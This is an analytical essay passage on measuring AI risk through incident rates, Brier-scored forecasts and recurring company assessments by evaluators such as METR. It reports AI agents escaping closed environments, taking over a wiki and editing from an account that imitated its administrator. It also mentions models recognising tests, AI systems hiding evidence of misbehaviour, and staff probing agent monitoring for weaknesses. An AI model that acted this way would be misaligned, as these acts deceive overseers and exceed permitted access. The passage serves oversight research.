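Incidents are more direct evidence of danger than test scores, but raw counts are misleading. Suppose an older model caused 10 reported incidents in 10 million runs, and its successor caused 40 in 80 million. The total quadrupled, but the number of incidents per run fell by half. If the company reported a quarter of the older model's incidents and all of the newer one's, the true rate fell even further, from four per million runs to 0.5.

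Researchers would need to agree on a severity scale before looking at the cases. It might run from breaking a rule inside a test to harming outsiders in a way that takes weeks to repair. Companies would have to report every incident above a certain level, along with the number of runs and the agents' access. Researchers would need to analyze frequency and severity separately, because newer models could misbehave less often but cause much more damage when they do.

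In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems. Such facts are still patchy. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counted three major incidents by early September in which agents got out of closed environments and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They made some edits from an account whose name imitated the administrator's, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin "e".

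The agents were imitating the administrator by late May, but the incident became public only around early September. On a chart ordered by disclosure date, it would come after the July attack on Hugging Face, although it started earlier. With so few cases, one late disclosure can change the apparent trend. Moody also considers "rogue" an unhelpful word for these events, so people may disagree about severity even when they agree on the facts.

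AISI's replays of its own incident avoid the problems of use and reporting, because every model faces the same situation and the evaluators see every run. But newer Claude models more often wrote that they were being tested, so evaluators would need scenarios that are harder to recognise as tests.

More capable agents could also distort the comparison by hiding more of what they do, because the number of recorded incidents could then fall while the danger grows. In an October post listed in its *Updates*, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. To count incidents reliably, companies would need logs that agents can't alter.

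### Scoring forecasts of risk

For the fourth test, forecasters would make predictions about a new model before a company starts using it. For example, they might estimate how likely its agents are to break into an outside organisation's systems within six months, or to run without permission for more than a day. All the forecasters would see the same information about the model's training, past behaviour and access to tools, but only half, chosen at random, would also see its capability scores. If the scores are a warning, that half should make more accurate forecasts.

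The Brier score is a standard way to compare forecasts. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the event follows two of ten releases. Someone who forecasts 20% every time gets 0.16. Someone who forecasts 60% before those two releases and 10% before the others gets 0.04.

This works only if the events are fairly common. If one company puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% per model and another puts it at 0.01%, the chance of ten releases without a catastrophe is about 90% by the first estimate and 99.9% by the second. Ten releases without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence about which company was right.

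Companies don't yet publish forecasts that would allow such a test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to do well on them. Cotra's forecasts of time horizons can be scored, but they concern ability, so they can't show whether ability predicts harm.

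Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research comes closer to meeting the test, because it includes a number that METR could use to check the company's August judgement afterwards. The view Anthropic and METR share, that the catastrophic risk was low, is harder to check because the absence of a catastrophe can't confirm it.

### Repeating assessments inside companies

The fifth test has to take place inside AI companies, because outsiders can't see their strongest models, their logs or most of their safeguards. Evaluators would ask the same questions at every major developer, perhaps every six months, and publish the answers. They would estimate how large a rogue deployment agents could start, how long it could last and which safeguards would stop it. A fixed schedule would prevent companies from timing the evaluations to suit themselves.

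METR has been working towards such a system. In late 2025 it planned to assess whole companies periodically, rather than single models, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. It tried the method at four companies in February and March 2026. In October it published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that AI companies lose control of their most advanced systems. That month it also adopted an approach to transparency that lets it disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the missing information.

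The assessments so far don't form a consistent series. METR lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. They were between about two weeks and more than five months apart and covered different subjects, including sabotage, automated research and misalignment. Two other exercises would be easier to repeat. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, and later one METR and one Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. If evaluators also gave each company's best agents the same task every six months, they could see whether agents find more of the weaknesses as their scores rise.

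The value of the published results depends on what a company can suppress. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. If a company secretly vetoed every worrying review, only reassuring ones would be published, whether or not the scores were a warning. By Bayes' rule, those reviews would give readers no reason to change their minds, because they would be equally likely in either case.

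Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Some evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the findings. The company can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

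Those redactions can be extensive, as METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic showed. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group of experts might have reached a different conclusion, and readers can't check METR's interpretation. Redactions mattered less in the pilot at four companies, where METR found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

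Access is also voluntary. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't dismiss them. Gyges's objection is strongest if METR is supposed to stop a company from doing something dangerous. The fifth test only requires evaluators to keep measuring and publishing. But a company could still withdraw access when the results started to get worse, and the published series would then look reassuring until it ended.

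According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, warned that inconsistent methods make companies' results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would stop companies from ending the series by withdrawing, but it would not settle who decides what to redact.
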